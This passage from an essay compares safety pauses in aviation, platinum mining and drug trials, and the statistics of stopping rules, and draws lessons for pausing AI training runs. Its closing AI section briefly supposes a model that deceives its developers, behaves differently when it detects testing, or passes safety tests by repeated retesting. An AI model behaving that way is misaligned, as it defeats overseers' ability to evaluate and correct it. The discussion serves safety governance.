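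BOAC's condition for restarting flights was a list of jobs, which a company can always finish even if the list misses the real fault. When the cause is unknown, as it may also be for an AI company that pauses over behaviour it cannot explain, a more useful condition would require new evidence that the danger has fallen. In 1954 that could have meant examining the engines first, or testing a complete aircraft instead of a section. BOAC could also have restarted on a smaller scale. After Naples, the last Comet overseas flew home from Ceylon without passengers at about 20,000 feet, where the cabin needs less pressure. Flying that way for months would have been expensive but put fewer lives at risk while the search for the cause went on.

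### Qantas and the A380

On 4 November 2010 an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 blew apart over Batam Island, Indonesia, shortly after take-off from Singapore. The crew landed safely with all 469 people on board. Qantas immediately and voluntarily grounded its A380s. According to the investigators' account in the FAA's *Quantas32 Safety Actions* (2022), the grounding was to last until the airline knew enough about the events leading to the failure to judge the risk. Unlike BOAC's condition, which depended on work its own staff could complete, this one depended on what investigators learned.

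That condition was much easier to set in 2010 because the aircraft had returned and investigators did not have to search the seabed for it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013) traced the failure to a fatigue crack. AVweb's *ATSB Releases Final Report On A380 Engine Failure* explains that a badly made oil pipe had cracked and started a fire, which caused a turbine disc to fail. Rolls-Royce, which made the engine, paid Qantas $88 million in compensation, so the airline did not bear the whole cost of the accident.

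Even so, some of the evidence arrived after the restart. The investigators issued their safety recommendation on the oil pipes on 1 December, and CAPA's *ATSB* shows that some of the A380s were back in service by the next day. Unlike the Comet's engineers, Qantas now had a particular part to inspect in every engine. It undertook to check the aircraft already in service within 24 hours, and the rest before they flew again.

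## Anglo American: a mining company that shut its own mine

In June 2007 the mining group Anglo American halted production at its largest platinum mine because of deaths from familiar causes, whereas BOAC and Qantas had each grounded their aircraft after a single failure that nobody could yet explain. Anglo American's subsidiary Anglo Platinum lost 25 workers in 2007 at the operations it managed. Rockfalls killed nine of them and accidents with vehicles and machinery killed six, according to Anglo Platinum's *Business Report* (2007). The company had lost 24 workers in each of 2004 and 2005, and 18 in 2006.

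The mine, at Rustenburg in South Africa, produced 942,000 ounces of platinum in 2006, a third of Anglo Platinum's output, according to *Sustainable Platinum* (2007). Crotty (2007), in *Angloplat's own audit slams safety standards*, reported that the company's own inspectors had raised concerns about its safety management as early as 1999 and had found more emphasis on blame than on fixing problems.

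### A week's halt, shaft by shaft

Cynthia Carroll, a geologist who had worked for the Canadian company Alcan, became Anglo American's chief executive in March 2007. By mid-June, 12 workers had died at Rustenburg that year, five of them within two weeks. On 18 June the company said it would suspend underground production there. Under the plan in Anglo American's *Anglo Platinum announces production suspension* (2007), each shaft would close for five to seven days. The closures would start on 22 June and be staggered over five weeks, so the whole mine would not stop at once. Staggering them gave managers more time with the workers at each shaft.

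During the closures, managers discussed safety with workers and unions, inspected workplaces and fixed whatever fell short of company standards. The company intended to protect workers' pay, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Angloplat puts people before profit*.

The announcement fixed the length of the halt in advance and listed the work to be done, but it gave no test for whether a shaft had become safer. BOAC's restart condition for the Comet had the same weakness, though at Rustenburg the main dangers were known. Some needed much longer than a week to fix. In November the company closed Rustenburg's Turffontein shaft for an expected 134 days to replace steelwork and service columns (Anglo Platinum, 2007). It is unclear whether the June inspections had found this problem.

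The company also held shorter safety stoppages at its other mines and drew up a three-year plan to start in 2008. The plan included language training, so that workers and supervisors could understand each other, and changes to working conditions, housing, transport and staff incentives.

### The objection from Anglo Platinum's chief executive

Carroll described the decision in a December 2012 talk reported by Fin24. On hearing of another death, Carroll immediately decided to shut the mine. Ralph Havenstein, who ran Anglo Platinum, replied that deaths were a fact of platinum mining in South Africa, and Carroll answered, "Not under my watch."

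In the June announcement, however, Havenstein supported the halt and called employee safety the company's highest priority. He resigned six weeks later, telling analysts that Anglo Platinum needed "new leadership and new insight to achieve these safety goals", according to Mail & Guardian's *Safety first as AngloPlat reviews output* (2007). Mail & Guardian's *All change at Anglo* (2007) quotes a source close to him who described Carroll's management style as "peremptory". The resignation makes a clash over safety believable, but the only source for the exact words is Carroll, who recounted them five years later.

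If Havenstein did say that deaths were a fact of platinum mining, the company's later record is evidence against that claim. Anglo Platinum, by then renamed Anglo American Platinum, reported in its *Annual Results Presentation 2011* (2012) that its Khomanani mine had reached four years without a death in the first half of 2011.

### What the halt cost

The company expected to lose between 10,000 and 15,000 ounces of platinum. By the end of July it put the loss at 38,000 ounces because production had been slow to restart, and it expected similar action at its other mines to cost another 65,000. Including the other metals in the ore, it earned R18,167 (about $2,580) for each ounce of platinum it sold that year. The Rustenburg halt therefore cost roughly

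```
38,000 ounces × R18,167 ≈ R690 million (about $98 million)
```

or 1.5% of the year's sales. Much of this income was delayed rather than lost, because the ore was still in the ground.

Anglo Platinum still made record headline earnings of R12.3 billion in 2007. Its *2007 Annual results* (2008) shows that lower sales volumes reduced earnings by about R1.7 billion, but higher metal prices added R5.4 billion. The company supplied more than a third of the world's platinum, so its stoppages could push up the price. Platinum rose to a record when the company closed three Rustenburg shafts after another death in October 2007, according to The Zimbabwean's *Safety issues threaten platinum production* (2007). The June halt paid for itself if it raised the average price of the company's metals over the year by as little as 1.5%.

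### Whether the halt saved lives

The figures for the rest of 2007 look encouraging. Deaths fell from 12 in the first half of the year to four in the second at Rustenburg, and from 18 to seven across all of Anglo Platinum's managed operations. The rate of lost-time injuries, those that keep someone off work, fell from 2.72 to 1.94.

Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because Carroll acted after an exceptionally bad run, and a more ordinary period usually follows whatever managers do. Seven deaths in half a year is only slightly better than the 2006 average of nine per half-year. In 2008, the first full year after the halt, 17 workers died, according to Anglo Platinum's *Business Report* (2008). That was only one fewer than in 2006.

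Rustenburg's output also fell by 167,800 ounces in 2007. Of that fall, 159,200 ounces came in the second half, when the mine was recovering from the halt and short of experienced workers. Fewer people working at the rock face would have meant fewer deaths even without any change in safety. But lower output can't explain the 2008 figure, because the company as a whole mined almost exactly as much platinum that year as in 2007.

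The injury figures are less reliable than the death figures. The company's 2007 report gives the number of reportable injuries as 485 in one place and 754 in another. The 2006 figure was 819, so injuries fell by either 41% or 8%.

Over a longer period, the comparison with other South African mines depends heavily on the starting year. The industry figures for 2006 and 2007 come from the Mail & Guardian, and those for 2011 and 2012 come from the government's mine inspectorate, as reported in Engineering News' *Mining fatalities hit record low*.

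| Year | Deaths at Anglo Platinum | Deaths at all South African mines |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 18 | 200 |
| 2007 | 25 | 221 |
| 2011 | 12 | 123 |
| 2012 | 7 | 112 |

Whether deaths fell more at the company than across the industry depends on the starting year. In 2012 the company pointed to a 52% fall since 2007, compared with 44% for the industry, but 2007 was its worst year of the four before the plan began. From 2006 to 2011, its deaths fell by 33% and the industry's by 38%. Its figure for 2012 is much better, but strikes stopped a lot of work that year, and Anglo American Platinum (2013) reported an 8% fall in output.

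The company had also shrunk, from over 85,000 employees and contractors in 2008 to 58,000 in 2011, according to Anglo American Platinum (2012). That works out at about 20 deaths per 100,000 workers in both years. The rate was lower in 2010, when about eight people died, so a few accidents can change it noticeably. The lost-time injury rate, which adjusts for hours worked, fell by 37% between 2007 and 2011, so safety probably did improve somewhat.

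If the halt also made other mines safer, comparing Anglo Platinum with the industry would understate the halt's effect. Fin24 credits Carroll with starting the practice of closing shafts after an accident, which had been "virtually unheard of" and which the government then adopted. Carroll also held safety summits and worked with the government and unions on a joint safety initiative. London Mining Network's *Anglo American has halved fatalities over 3 years* (2010) reports that Carroll linked the group-wide improvement to these efforts.

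But the industry had other reasons to improve. Companies, unions and the government had already agreed in 2003 on safety targets for 2013, according to Sowetan's *Health and safety of all individuals is paramount* (2007). In October 2007 an accident trapped 3,200 miners underground for 42 hours, and President Thabo Mbeki ordered a national safety audit, SAnews reported. Mineworkers went on strike over safety, and the government reviewed the law.

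Deaths across the industry have kept falling, to a provisional 41 in 2025. Stoddard (2026), in *In 2025, 41 SA miners were killed at work*, attributes the decline to technology, mechanisation, tighter regulation, unions, investors and initiatives by chief executives. Anglo American Platinum had its first year without a death at its managed operations in 2019, but it had already sold the Rustenburg mines in 2016. The June 2007 halt may well have saved lives that year, but the evidence does not show that it caused most of the later decline.

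### Why Carroll could stop the mine

Carroll had been in charge for three months and had no part in the decisions that had made Rustenburg dangerous, so she could close the mine without admitting a personal mistake. Havenstein, who had run Anglo Platinum for four years, might have had to admit one. The halt was also easier to defend because, after five deaths in two weeks, Carroll did not have to persuade anyone that the danger was real, which is the usual difficulty with stopping early.

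Carroll also had the power to enforce the decision. Anglo American owned about 75% of Anglo Platinum, so Havenstein could object but was unlikely to win. A miner with stop-work authority can halt a job, but not every shaft of a mine. In Anglo American's *Annual Report 2008* (2008), the board later praised Carroll's "strong personal commitment" to safety.

Anglo Platinum also faced unusually weak competition. No rival could quickly have taken its customers, because a new platinum mine takes years to start producing and most other South African producers were having trouble with strikes, staff shortages or safety closures. Northam Platinum, a smaller rival, for example, shut its mine after a rockfall killed a worker. A company in a close race would find it much harder to halt work. So would a company whose new product had not yet hurt anyone, because its chief executive could not point to a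 recent run of deaths.

### How voluntary it was

Anglo Platinum's announcement presented the halt as management's decision, made in consultation with Anglo American, and mentioned no order from an inspector. The halt was therefore voluntary, but the company was already under pressure. Earlier in June, after four deaths in a week at Rustenburg, the National Union of Mineworkers had condemned "the lack of training and failure to follow safety procedures" there, according to Mines and Communities (2007). The union fully supported the halt.

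The government could also have intervened. The mining lawyer Warren Beech explains in Engineering News' *Enforcement of Section 54 stoppages ‘unclear, inconsistent’* that Section 54 of the mine safety law lets an inspector close a workplace or a whole mine if a reasonable person would think someone's health or safety was at risk. The danger need not be imminent, whereas the US offshore rule lets a worker stop work only if it is.

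Inspectors used the power at Anglo Platinum's own mines 27 times in 2007, although the company said the stoppages came mainly towards the end of the year. Closures on safety grounds were therefore less rare than Fin24 suggests. By mid-2008, inspectors were closing operations for investigation and repairs whenever a worker died. If the deaths at Rustenburg had come a year later, inspectors would probably have closed the shafts where they happened. Carroll went further by stopping every shaft, including those with no recent death.

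### When inspectors stopped the mines more often

By 2011 inspectors were ordering 81 stoppages a year at the company's own mines. The company lost 161,200 ounces of platinum output to Section 54 orders that year, including its share of losses at joint ventures, according to results slides from Anglo American Platinum. That was more than four times the loss from the halt at Rustenburg. The company attributed about 109,000 ounces of the 2011 loss to stoppages that it said covered too much of a mine.

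Other companies went to court. Miningmx's *More to follow Northam's lead over stoppages* reported that Northam persuaded the Labour Court to set aside one order temporarily. Sibanye, which bought the Rustenburg mines, sued the government for R26 million over stoppages at its Kroondal operation after a fatal accident, according to SA Labour News' *NUM disappointed as Sibanye sues state for safety stoppage losses*. The mineworkers' union replied that Section 54 had saved lives. Engineering News' *DMR denies using MHSA for its own gains* reported that when Anglo American Platinum and the gold producer AngloGold Ashanti complained that inspectors used the power too often, the government answered that companies could challenge any order they thought groundless.

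The companies had a point about scope, since closing a whole mine over a fault in one tunnel idles thousands of people without making the tunnel any safer. The University of Cape Town's *The Mine Health and Safety Report* (2018) describes advice to inspectors not to take a "sledgehammer to crack a nut" by stopping mines over minor breaches. It also suggests that the government was eager to use its power to stop mines because of the industry's exploitation of black mineworkers, during apartheid and since. Anglo Platinum was in a weak position to object to broad closures in principle, because it had itself stopped every shaft at Rustenburg, though in that case it chose the timing and could stagger the work.

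About three-quarters of the platinum production that the company lost to Section 54 orders in 2011 was lost in stoppages that did not follow a death. Those orders were the hardest to justify to a mine manager because no one had been killed. But they were the only orders that could stop work before anyone had died, whereas Carroll halted work after twelve deaths.

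## Drug trials: stopping rules written in advance

At Rustenburg, Carroll had to decide after the deaths had happened how many were too many. A company testing a drug on sick people knows that some may die whatever it does, so before the first patient joins, it needs to decide what pattern of deaths would stop the trial. It often also gives the running count of deaths to people outside the company.

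### Who sees the results and who decides

The company or institution responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, first writes a protocol specifying who may take part, how many patients the trial needs, which outcome it will count and how statisticians will analyse the results. Each patient is then randomly assigned to the new drug or to a comparison, such as an older drug or a placebo (a dummy treatment). In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment. Results become "unblinded" once somebody sorts them by treatment, even if the groups are labelled only A and B.

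The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strongly recommends a data monitoring committee for trials whose patients risk death or serious illness. US rules require one only for certain emergency research done without every patient's consent. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a nonbinding draft guidance, describes how a committee should work. The sponsor usually helps choose the members, who are mostly doctors, with at least one statistician. The sponsor pays them, but they should have no other financial ties to it or its direct competitors. People with strong views about the treatment should not usually serve.

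The committee follows a charter that it and the sponsor should agree on before anyone analyses interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter covers how often the committee meets, which data it sees, what it may recommend and what would justify stopping early. At each meeting, the sponsor can join an open session about matters such as recruitment and dropouts. Only the members and the statistician who prepared the figures attend the closed session, where they examine the unblinded results. The committee then gives the sponsor a recommendation, usually to continue the trial, and shares as few of the figures as possible.

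In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) explained why it matters to keep interim results secret from the doctors in a trial. A doctor who knew that one treatment was slightly ahead could hardly give the next patient the other one, even though the lead might be due to chance. If every doctor acted on such hints, no trial would last long enough to give a clear answer, and future patients would be worse off.

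A sponsor that ignores the committee's warning takes a considerable risk, even though the committee can only advise and seems much less powerful than a mine inspector, who can issue orders. The recommendation is in writing, the sponsor must investigate whether it has to report the side effects that prompted the warning to the FDA, and the FDA may ask for the committee's records after the trial.

Many trials have had a committee or regular reviews without a clear rule for stopping. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that 33 had analysed their results while the trial was still running. Of the 38 investigators who answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none. Tyson, Pedroza and colleagues (2016), in *Stopping guidelines for an effectiveness trial*, found that protocols were still often vague about when to stop.

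### A stopping rule in numbers

Suppose that an invented trial compares a new painkiller with an old one in two groups of equal size, and counts heart attacks. If the drugs are equally safe, each heart attack is as likely to happen in one group as in the other, like a coin landing heads or tails. The gap between the groups then has a standard error, roughly the size that chance would typically produce, equal to the square root of the total:

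```
gap in standard errors
  = (heart attacks on new drug − heart attacks on old drug) / √(all heart attacks)
```

Chance alone produces a gap of more than about two standard errors 5% of the time, and more than three about 0.27% of the time. Medical researchers commonly accept the 5% standard when they analyse a finished trial, but here the committee looks at the data after every 20 heart attacks.

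| Look | New drug | Old drug | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 27 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 36 | 24 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 45 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 53 | 47 | 0.6 |

With a threshold of two standard errors, the committee would have stopped the trial at the second look and concluded that the new drug caused heart attacks. By the fifth look, the two groups had nearly the same heart attack figures. The Haybittle–Peto rule, named after J. L. Haybittle and Richard Peto, requires a gap of about three standard errors to stop a trial early. At the second look, that would have required at least 30 heart attacks in one group against 10 in the other. The actual gap was smaller, so the trial would have continued.

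The lower bar fails because every look gives luck another chance to cross it. For two equally good treatments, Pocock put the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% with one look, 14% with five and 19% with ten. Under the Haybittle–Peto rule, the committee can make four interim looks at three standard errors and still use the ordinary bar at the end:

```
four interim looks:  4 × 0.27% ≈ 1.1% at most
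final look:                      5%
whole trial:                     about 6% at most
```

Pocock proposed using the same, moderately strict threshold at every look at the data, which is about 2.4 standard errors for five looks. When he applied it to a real comparison of two lymphoma treatments, the difference at the fifth look passed the ordinary test but not the stricter one, and he called it interesting but inconclusive.

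His method requires the organisers to fix the number of interim analyses beforehand. The Haybittle–Peto rule doesn't, which helps when an unexpected concern arises. The organisers of *CRISTAL*, an Australian trial of aspirin and heparin for preventing blood clots after hip and knee replacements, had planned no interim analysis. A year into recruitment, they became worried about clots and deaths in one group and set up a monitoring board. Before anyone did the analysis, they agreed on a stopping threshold equivalent to about 3.3 standard errors. The board recommended continuing after its first analysis in September 2020. The result of the second, in November, exceeded the threshold, and recruitment ended in December.

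### Why harm often needs less proof

The FDA says it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. Tyson and colleagues give similar advice, citing the duty to protect patients and the need to spend limited research money on treatments likely to work. For example, a patient who leaves a trial of a new painkiller can generally go back to an old one, but a patient who stays may have a heart attack.

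A looser rule also produces more false alarms, like the one at the second look in the invented trial. Tyson and colleagues warn that wrongly abandoning a good treatment can hurt many future patients.

Some trials therefore use a strict bar for harm too. *DOuble SEquential External Defibrillation for Refractory Ventricular Fibrillation (DOSE VF)* is the protocol for a trial of different ways to shock a heart that ordinary defibrillation has failed to restart. It planned a single analysis after 450 patients and required a gap of about 3.3 standard errors to stop for harm. Such a strict bar is easier to defend here than in a painkiller trial, because these patients are already close to death and have few alternatives.

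### AstraZeneca's pause

Counting cases works well for heart attacks, but one trial may never have enough cases of a very rare illness. On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford stopped giving their experimental COVID-19 vaccine to volunteers worldwide because one person in the British trial had an unexplained illness. Mahase reported in *Covid-19* that AstraZeneca called the pause routine. More than 20,000 people had joined the trials. The University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020) notes that their follow-up appointments continued, so researchers could keep watching for side effects.

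The length of the pause varied widely between countries:

| Country | Restart | Days stopped | Who cleared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 12 September | 6 | Independent safety committee and the medicines regulator |
| Brazil | 14 September | 8 | Health regulator and national research ethics body |
| South Africa, India | By 2 October | At most 26 | National regulators |
| Japan | 2 October | 26 | Restarted after talks with the regulator |
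| United States | Authorised 23 October | 47 | FDA |

The British dates come from PBS's *Oxford and AstraZeneca resume coronavirus vaccine trial* (2020), the Brazilian ones from the University of Oxford's *Brazilian trial of Oxford vaccine resumes*, and the Japanese one from BusinessLIVE's *AstraZeneca vaccine trial restarts in Japan* (2020). AstraZeneca began the halt voluntarily but needed the FDA's permission to end it in the United States. According to the company's *FDA authorises restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 vaccine US Phase III trial*, the FDA reviewed safety data from every country before agreeing that the trial could resume.

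The FDA took nearly eight times as long as the British authorities to reach the same conclusion. The extra weeks may have ruled out something the British decision had left open, so the difference does not prove that either was wrong. But COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day, so if the vaccine worked, an unnecessarily long pause could also lead to deaths.

AstraZeneca explained the pause to the public badly. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the company announced it only after the health news site STAT asked about it, and gave no details of the illness. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, then told investors on a private call that the volunteer was a woman with symptoms consistent with transverse myelitis, a rare inflammation of the spinal cord. FDAnews' *AstraZeneca Resumes Phase 3 COVID-19 Vaccine Trial in UK* reported that the company denied he had confirmed the diagnosis. Fortune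 (2020) reported that the director of the US National Institutes of Health had told a Senate committee about a "spinal cord problem".

When the British trial restarted, Oxford and AstraZeneca had not explained how it had been judged safe. The vaccine researcher Marie-Paule Kieny said in Scientific American's *Coronavirus Vaccine U.K. Trial Restarts, but Scientists Question Lack of Transparency* that "trust needs transparency". The volunteer's privacy was a good reason to withhold medical details, but not to tell investors more than the public. AstraZeneca could have published the committee's reasoning without identifying anyone.

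Even a careful pause could not have revealed every danger. In 2021 regulators linked the vaccine to a clotting disorder that affected very roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 recipients. Researchers would probably not have seen a single case among 20,000 volunteers, only some of whom had received the vaccine.

### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in the United States in 1999. Its VIGOR trial gave about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Vioxx roughly halved serious stomach and bowel problems, but patients who took it had more heart attacks. The published figures reflected 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and four on naproxen. Three more Vioxx patients had heart attacks that the paper left out. The formula from the invented trial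 gives a rough idea of how strong the warning was:

```
published count:  (17 − 4) / √21 ≈ 2.8 standard errors
full count:       (20 − 4) / √24 ≈ 3.3 standard errors
```

Including the three missing cases takes the gap past the Haybittle–Peto threshold. In 2005 the journal's editors issued an expression of concern about the omission. The authors replied that the cases occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. The calculation also somewhat overstates the strength of the warning, because Merck had designed VIGOR to count stomach problems, and a trial that records many side effects will show some large gaps by chance.

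According to a 2007 NPR timeline, in late 1999 the VIGOR trial's data monitoring committee saw more heart problems and deaths among Vioxx patients but let the trial continue.

Merck attributed the gap in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck kept selling Vioxx and added the heart findings to the drug's label in April 2002, after long negotiations with the FDA.

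The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. In September 2004 its safety board recommended stopping because of heart attacks and strokes. Merck stopped the trial and, on 30 September, voluntarily withdrew the drug worldwide. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had suffered heart attacks, strokes or similar events. By the same rough formula, that gap is only 2.4 standard errors, which makes it statistically weaker than the warning from VIGOR. But because APPROVe compared Vioxx with a placebo, Merck could no longer explain the gap by saying that the comparison drug protected the heart.

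Merck's shares fell by about 27% that day, reducing its market value by some $27 billion. Vioxx had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, so investors were probably expecting lawsuits as well as lost sales. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US claims, without admitting fault. A fall like this could discourage another company from withdrawing a drug. But one case is weak evidence of how investors usually react, so economists study large numbers of product recalls.

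In *The Lancet*, Jüni and colleagues (2004) combined the results of 18 trials and concluded that Vioxx's heart risk was clear by the end of 2000 and that Merck should have withdrawn the drug years earlier. Merck answered that its earlier placebo trials had shown no excess heart risk and that it had acted within days of the APPROVe findings. The FDA had also seen the VIGOR results and left the drug on sale.

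Merck's defence is reasonable for the first months after VIGOR, when naproxen might have explained part of the gap, but much weaker for the following years. Merck kept selling Vioxx on the basis of an unproven explanation and never completed a trial designed mainly to measure the heart risk, so the answer came from a study of colon growths instead. Graham and colleagues (2005), also in *The Lancet*, estimated that Vioxx had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States while it was on sale.

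### What could carry over to AI training

Before a training run begins, an AI company could write a charter that names the tests, when staff will run them during training, which results would stop the run and what must be true before it restarts. People with no stake in the launch date could see the raw results first. These could be embedded evaluators, the outside assessors who work inside some AI companies. The company could also limit a pause as AstraZeneca did, by stopping further training while continuing to study the model it already has.

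The arithmetic of repeated looks applies too, and it can also work against safety. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If staff make small changes that don't remove the danger and rerun the test up to five times, the chance that it passes at least once is

```
1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%
```

if the results are independent. A charter would therefore need to limit retests or count the failures as well as the pass.

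The greatest difficulty in writing similar rules for AI is deciding what to count. Everyone agrees that a heart attack is a harm, and a drug trial can compare how many occur in two groups of thousands of people. The worst harms people fear from AI have not happened, and the first might be a catastrophe. Developers can instead count warning signs, such as the share of restricted biology questions a model answers, but experts disagree about how much added risk a given score indicates. A training run also has no placebo group. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when counting heart attacks.

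Blinding would also be hard for AI developers to copy. Merck's staff did not need to see unblinded results to keep a trial running, but developers often need to examine a model's failures to correct them. They could still let someone else decide whether to stop.

The Vioxx case suggests one way to write a useful stopping rule even when people disagree about what a warning means. Before VIGOR began, Merck could have promised to halt sales if the trial showed a large excess of heart attacks, and to keep them halted until a placebo trial had tested any explanation that cleared the drug. An AI company could likewise promise to pause training if a test result suggests that a model is deceiving its developers. Staff who thought the result came from a flaw in the test would then have to show this before training resumed.

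## Commercial pressure: what studies of many firms show

BP's cost targets at Macondo and the fall in Merck's shares after it withdrew Vioxx are examples of commercial pressure, but a few famous cases cannot show how much it usually matters. Every company has a budget and a schedule, so anyone who investigates a disaster will find some pressure to carry on. To learn whether pressure makes accidents more likely, researchers have to compare many firms, including those that had no accidents.

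Economists can rarely count halts directly, because most companies don't have to report them. Instead, they count accidents and injuries at firms under different amounts of financial strain. They also study product recalls, which are halts that companies have to announce.

### Profits, debt and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She estimated how an airline's accident rate varied with its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. She controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and the improvement in safety over time. She used the previous year's margin because the expense of an accident lowers the margin that year, which could make low profits look like the cause.

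When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation), it had 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42, or one fewer accident in every four million flights. The estimate was 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in better and worse years. That makes it less likely that the result arose only because some airlines had good managers who delivered both profits and safety.

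The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect at the largest. She suggests that the largest airlines could raise money more easily, or that the FAA supervised them more closely. But accidents were so rare, at 1.3 per airline per year, that the difference between large and small airlines could be due to chance. Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident and are much more common. Each extra point of margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at the smaller airlines, but with more at the largest. These figures are harder to trust because a careful airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one.

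Companies in other industries seem to have more injuries when they carry more debt. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched official injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the next year. Injuries that kept someone off work rose by 6.5%. The average workplace had about 41 injuries a year per 1,000 employees, so a 5.6% increase is about two more injuries per 1,000 employees.

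Debt and injuries might rise together because companies borrow to cover the cost of injuries, or because bad management leads to both. Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries in one year did not predict debt in the next, which counts against the first explanation. To address the possibility of bad management, they looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety.

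| Event | Companies affected | Effect on their cash |
|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | More |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | Less |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers that also owned other businesses | More when oil was expensive |

For each event, the researchers paired affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones and compared how their injuries changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Injuries broadly fell when companies received more cash and rose when they had less. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by roughly 8% to 12%.

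The oil comparison covers only 19 companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge that they cannot rule out some other difference between the paired workplaces. They also cite a smaller study by Filer and Golbe (2003), which found that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. They respond that a firm can cut spending in ways that hurt people without breaking any rule an inspector checks. This is plausible, since much of what they count as safety spending goes to training, supervision and staff time. The benefits of this spending arrive slowly and are hard to measure, so a manager short of cash can cut it without any immediate effect.

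Lenders may add to the pressure. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain influence over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that the cost cuts these creditors push for lead to more injuries among ordinary employees.

### Within reach of a target

A company with healthy profits and little debt can still be under pressure if investors expect a particular result. When eBay missed analysts' forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share, its share price fell 22%.

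Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether workers are injured more often when companies are under pressure to meet earnings expectations. They used more than 35,000 annual injury records from workplaces owned by 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They focused on companies that had matched analysts' forecasts or beaten them by no more than two cents, as UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* explains. These companies are the most likely to have strained to meet the forecasts.

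Companies that met or just beat analysts' earnings forecasts had roughly 12% more injuries than other companies, according to Caskey and Ozel's summary of their research, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). The gap was wider where output per worker had risen and where the company had cut discretionary spending. This suggests staff worked faster or longer, with less training and supervision. But companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used a much broader category of spending instead.

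They also had to infer the pressure from the fact that a company had only just met its forecast. Such a company may have pushed its staff to get there. Or it may have had an unexpected rush of orders, which would bring overtime, injuries and better earnings without anyone deciding to take more risk. But a rush of orders would not easily explain why the gap was smaller in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a company's insurance costs more, and at companies that depend on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. In all three cases, managers had a more immediate reason to care about injuries.

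Madsen found a similar pattern in airline accidents, using data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to Brigham Young University, where Madsen works, an accident was most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal. For every 10% that performance differed from the goal in either direction, an accident became 7% less likely. This partly conflicts with Rose's result. Both results suggest that an airline that comfortably beats its goal is safer than one that just reaches it, but Rose's model predicts that an airline far below its goal is the most dangerous. Madsen's data start four years after Rose's end and cover many more airlines, so both results could be right for their own data.

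One explanation for Madsen's result is that managers take risks to meet a target only while they can still reach it. This explanation doesn't fit Macondo very well, because the well was already six weeks late and far over budget.

Other research points to the stock market as a source of pressure. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 article reporting that injury rates were 10% higher at companies targeted by short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. It also describes 2020 research showing that listed companies' safety records improved in the two years after private equity firms bought them and took them off the stock market. This improvement is surprising because buyouts usually load a company with debt, which on Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence should have led to more injuries.

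The buyout research is weak evidence that listing on a stock market makes a company less safe. Private equity owners usually plan to sell the company within a few years and want a clean record to show buyers, so the improvement may come from those plans rather than from no longer having to meet quarterly forecasts. None of these researchers followed companies as they went public.

### When production is worth more

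Commercial pressure can come from a lack of money, but a company with plenty of cash may also be reluctant to stop because each day's work has become so valuable. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, separated the two pressures in American metal mines using short-term changes in world metal prices, which are largely outside a mine's control. When prices rose, injuries increased substantially and mines broke more safety rules. But when a mine received more cash without its output becoming more valuable, injuries fell.

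A boom therefore has two opposite effects on safety, and in these mines the harmful effect was larger. This makes Anglo American's 2007 halt at Rustenburg look more unusual, because platinum prices were high and each lost ounce cost the company more.

Metal miners can often produce more by taking risks and seldom lose the whole mine to an accident, whereas even a minor fault in a nuclear plant can stop production for days. When US electricity markets opened to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers had feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares the reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales.

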